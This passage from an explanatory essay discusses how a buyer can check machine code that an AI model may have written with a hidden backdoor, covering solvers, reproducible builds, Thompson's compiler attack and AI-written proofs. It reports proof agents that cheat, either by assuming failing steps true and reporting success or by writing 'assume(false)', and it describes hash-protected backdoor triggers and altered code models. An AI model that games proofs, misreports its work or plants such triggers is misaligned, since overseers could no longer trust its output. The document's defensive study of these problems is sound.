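The "mod 2³²" is there because the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a result. With 8-bit numbers, for example, 37 is `00100101`. Multiplying it by 8 gives 296, and the processor keeps 296 − 256 = 40. Shifting it left by three bits gives `00101000`, which is also 40. For 32-bit numbers, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no x makes the two results differ, so a single query covers all 4.3 billion inputs.

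If the machine code also had a branch that returns 0 when x is 2,718,281, the solver would return "satisfiable" and 2,718,281, the value that triggers the branch.

Real validators check something slightly weaker than equality, called refinement. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it for the intermediate code inside the LLVM compiler. Leaving out one special case, it has two rules:

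- If the source returns a well-defined value, the translated code must return the same value.
- If the source does something that the language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero, the translated code may do anything.

Compilers need the second rule for many optimizations, but under this rule the machine code could run a payload on an input for which the source has no defined meaning and still pass.

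Optimized code is also hard to validate. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, review earlier attempts. Sewell and colleagues compared the binary of seL4, a small operating system kernel, with its 9,500 lines of C. At a low optimization setting, all functions passed except three with nested loops. At a higher setting, only 145 of 225 functions passed. A tool called Dynamo validated 64 of the 72 procedures in a compression program at the lower setting and 54 at the higher one.

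The functions that failed validation presumably had no hidden behavior, so a buyer who rejected everything the validator couldn't confirm would reject a lot of good code. The problem would probably be worse for code that a model had optimized in unusual ways.

The solver sometimes fails to reach an answer even on very simple code. Alive2, the standard validator for LLVM, ran for two hours without confirming that (x / y) · y never exceeds x for 32-bit whole numbers. It also checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it could miss a trigger that needs more repetitions. Liao and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write proofs for Lean, a proof assistant, which confirmed the division example in under six minutes.

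The buyer has to trust both the solver and the validator's description of what each instruction does. If the solver reports a difference, anyone can check it by running both versions on the input it found, but a result of "unsatisfiable" means it found no such input, so there is nothing to run. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors that made four solvers, including the widely used Z3, wrongly report "unsatisfiable". Philipp's remedy is to make the solver output a certificate of its reasoning, which a much smaller, formally verified program then checks.

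### Translating binaries with GPT-4

One published system uses a solver to check machine-level code from a language model. The system, LLMSBT, translates programs for x86-64 processors into assembly for 64-bit ARM processors (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *No More Translation at Runtime*).

LLMSBT first disassembles the program and cuts it into snippets, usually of one to three instructions. A snippet contains no branches and changes each register at most once. GPT-4 translates each snippet, and the analysis framework angr works out a formula for every register and memory value that the original and translated versions produce. As in the example about multiplying by 8, Z3 then checks whether the two versions can start with the same values and end with different ones. If they can, GPT-4 receives the mismatch and tries again, up to five times.

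Once a translation passes, LLMSBT stores it as a rule and applies it to similar snippets. The team collected 3,149 rules for less than $130, or about four cents each. The rules cover 148 x86-64 instructions. GPT-4 failed on some snippets, so the researchers wrote another 68 rules for those by hand. A current model would probably need less help.

Liu and colleagues translated 23 programs totaling about 219,000 lines of source code. All 23 gave the expected results on their test cases. On one test machine, they took 1.03 to 1.86 times as long to run as versions compiled directly for ARM.

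However, no solver compared the complete programs. Liu and colleagues argue that correct snippets form a correct program if they have no hidden effects on one another and calls to outside libraries work properly. LLMSBT handles only single-threaded C programs without obfuscation and leaves out an older family of floating-point instructions.

This design appeals to an inspector because it limits what the model can change. GPT-4 writes a few instructions at a time, and each piece must match the original on every input, so a new branch with a secret trigger would fail the check. But a backdoor already in the x86 program would pass the check and remain in the output. The model also can't reorganize a whole computation, which is how GPT-6 Astra achieved its largest speed gains on graphics processors.

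### Rebuilding the program from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Developers have to specify the exact version of every tool and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Several independent parties can then build the program and compare their files with the published one.

A match shows that the published file came from that source and those tools. If SolarWinds' builds had been reproducible, a second build on a machine that the attackers didn't control would probably have exposed SUNBURST. The check would not have exposed the xz backdoor if everyone had built from the infected release packages, because all their builds would have produced the same library. So the buyer still has to trust the source and the tools.

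Reproducible builds are little help in checking machine code that a model writes directly, because there is no source to rebuild from. An operator who had saved the model, the prompts and all the settings might be able to generate the same bytes again. But a match would show only that this model wrote the program, and any backdoor in the first copy would also be in the second.

A buyer could instead ask the model for source code and compile it with a familiar compiler. This gives up any speed gained by having the model write the machine code itself.

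### Thompson's compiler

Reproducible builds also fail as a check if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how to make such a compiler almost impossible to detect by reading source code.

When the altered compiler compiles the Unix login program, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code that makes both changes. The attacker can then delete every trace of this code from the compiler's source. Anyone who recompiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler.

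Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts that Thompson tried a compiler that secretly added code on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. The compiler also altered the disassembler to hide the added code. An inspector who relies on binary analysis therefore has to trust the analysis tools too.

Wheeler's countermeasure, an idea that Henry Spencer first posted in 1998, uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its source s and the second compiler T. Let c(s, X) be the file that results from compiling s with compiler X:

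1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. Otherwise the comparison in step 4 wouldn't work.
2. Compile s with T to get B = c(s, T). T translates code in its own way, so B's bytes will usually differ from A's, but B should behave as s prescribes.
3. Compile s with B to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, byte for byte.

If A is a faithful translation of the source that B was compiled from, A and B should produce identical output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's addition and T doesn't insert it, neither B nor c(s, B) contains the addition, so c(s, B) differs from A.

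T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this result. An attacker would have to put a matching addition into both compilers to go undetected, so two compilers written by the same AI model would be a poor choice. The method shows only that A corresponds to its source, s, so a backdoor that is visible in s also passes.

A code model that someone has altered resembles Thompson's compiler, since it adds code to certain programs and behaves normally otherwise. Wheeler's method doesn't work on such a model, because a model comes from training rather than from compiling readable source code, and two unaltered models given the same task will almost never write identical programs.

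### Code that comes with a proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which lets a buyer accept machine code from someone they don't trust at all:

1. The buyer publishes a rule that the program must obey.
2. The author delivers the machine code with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The buyer's software works out from the rule and the machine code exactly which statement needs a proof.
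4. A small checker goes through the author's proof step by step and accepts it only if it proves that statement.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine, so the author does nearly all the work. If somebody changes the machine code afterward, the statement to be proved usually changes too, and the old proof no longer matches it.

For the `sudo` example, the rule could be:

- for every password p, the program returns `AUTH_SUCCESS` only if `verify(p)` does

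The backdoored version breaks this rule for `let_me_in`, so no valid proof exists, however well the author disguises the string. Protecting the trigger with a hash keeps fuzzing and symbolic execution from finding it, but there is still no valid proof, because the author would have to prove the false claim that no secret input exists.

The buyer has to trust the checker, the description of the processor and the rule. Early work on proof-carrying code mostly used memory-safety rules, which allow a program to read and write only the memory assigned to it. The `sudo` backdoor satisfies such a rule because it only changes a result that the program is allowed to change.

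Writing the proofs also took too much work for most software. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou describe compilers that generate a proof along with the code, but each compiler can do this only for its own output.

### Proofs written by AI agents

According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 reached a new level of ability in formal proof. A model can guess at proofs freely because the proof checker rejects the wrong ones. Four projects from 2026 show how much progress this approach has made on low-level code.

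For *s2n-bignum-bench*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a model to prove statements that human experts had already proved about hand-tuned assembly routines in one of Amazon's cryptographic libraries. Liao and colleagues tested a model on short fragments of compiler code, half of which contained deliberate or real errors that the model had to expose. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had agents prove that programs on the Ethereum blockchain match a readable specification. These programs run as bytecode on a simulated machine, not directly on a processor.

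Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) came closest to ordinary machine code in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They directed AI agents that proved a theorem about the compiled binary of xv6, a small teaching version of Unix for RISC-V processors.

| Work | Code | AI model | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Cryptographic assembly for x86 and ARM | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3% of 2,284 statements proved | One attempt each, without tools |
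| Liao and colleagues | Compiler code before and after a change | GPT-5.5 | 147 of 148 changes proved or refuted | At most two hours each |
| Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou | Nine larger Ethereum programs | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 9 proved | 6 to 35 hours each |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel and several user programs | Claude | One theorem about the whole system | 102 days |

The first and third rows differ partly because the models improved during the year, and partly because the later agents could run the checker, read its error messages and keep working for hours, while GPT-5.3-Codex had to write each proof in a single attempt.

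The xv6 theorem describes exactly what may appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. The theorem covers several other commands, every way the instructions of the machine's eight processor cores could interleave, and power failures at any moment. It is about the bytes of the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6.

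They didn't have to read the proofs, about 1.3 million lines of agent-written text. To understand what the theorem means, a reader still has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions, along with the official description of the processor.

None of the code in the table was machine code written directly by an AI model. The Amazon routines come closest, because people wrote them in assembly and no compiler shaped them. A proof might be easier to produce if a model writes it together with the program, since the model could avoid code that is hard to reason about.

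An agent under pressure to produce a proof may also cheat. Philipp cites an agent that assumed the failing parts of a proof were true and then reported success. In another project, a model learned to write `assume(false)`, which makes any statement provable. Automatic checks can catch these tricks by listing every assumption in a finished proof, as Rao et al. and Kaashoek and Zeldovich did.

The agent might also weaken the specification until it is easy to satisfy. In Philipp's system, people and separate agents review each specification, and the system then blocks the agents that write the code from changing it. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the software that enforces the procedure let some through in six places, which Philipp fixed before testing the system again.

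### What a valid proof can leave out

If the reference itself contains the backdoor, every check succeeds. A faithful translation of the `sudo` source with `let_me_in` in it passes translation validation and double compilation, and can be reproduced exactly. An inspector still has to look for the backdoor, but can read source code instead of machine code.

Specifications have the same weakness if they come from the code. In the Ethereum project, a script drafts the specification by translating the program's source, and an agent then corrects it until it matches the bytecode. This is a sensible way to find compiler errors, but a backdoor in the source would end up in the specification, and the proof would still succeed. A person can read the nine specifications, which are 74 to 1,884 lines long, while the longest proof has about 200,000 lines.

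Even a careful specification may omit the behavior that matters. The xv6 kernel had a fault in `kill`, the call that stops a process. If a program called `kill` on process 0, the kernel marked an unused slot, and some later process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it only when they wrote down what `kill` was supposed to do.

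Leaks are another large gap in these proofs. The xv6 theorem doesn't rule out one process passing data to another, and the Ethereum proofs ignore the events a program records. Most proofs also don't cover how long code takes to run, so a program could give the right answers and still reveal a secret key through small delays. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which has AI agents write verified security software, needed separate timing tests because its proof tool can't check timing. But according to Rao and colleagues, recent work on the Amazon library also covers the rule that running time must not depend on secrets.

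A proof is still much stronger evidence than a clean report from a detector, because it covers every input for the behavior it describes. The inspector can use the specification and the list of things to trust to identify what the proof leaves out, then examine those gaps with other tools.

### Large programs and falling costs

The xv6 kernel has only 8,725 machine instructions. The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, or about 34 cents per instruction. At that rate, proving a program with a million instructions would cost about $340,000. The cost might grow faster, because larger programs have more interacting parts, or more slowly, because much of the work on xv6 went into a reusable framework.

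That price also excludes the work of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, experts who wrote about 6,000 prompts over more than three months. Their agents read 174 billion tokens, mostly text they had already processed, and the bill would probably have been far higher at ordinary per-token prices. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) calls the price of such model use "prohibitively high" and notes that the proof for seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C involves about 70,000 separate goals.

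But proof is becoming more practical. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou ran their whole evaluation in one month on two $200 subscriptions, and agents completed four of the nine proofs from the first prompt alone. They cite a team of three experts who verified several pieces of systems software with AI agents in a month and estimated that the work would have taken six months by hand. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how, in five weeks, one researcher with consumer subscriptions went from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design sent for manufacture. Hickey argues that proof now saves effort, because it lets one person direct many agents without reading their work.

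Small updates need less work than the first proof. After a change to xv6, the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proof. For one Ethereum wallet program, repairs after source changes took under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. But when the researchers switched to a different compilation method, which changed the bytecode throughout, the repair took 11 hours and 14 prompts. A model that rewrites the whole binary for every update would probably make similarly long repairs necessary.

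If a program is too large to verify with a proof, the buyer can confine it instead. xv6 has a sandbox, a restricted mode for programs that nobody has verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem implies that a program in the sandbox can't damage the kernel or change any files except those it was given access to when it started. It can still print anything on the screen until the next restart. Confinement limits what a backdoor can do even if nobody finds it. It works for an image converter, which needs very little access, but not for `sudo`, whose purpose is to grant the access that a sandbox withholds.
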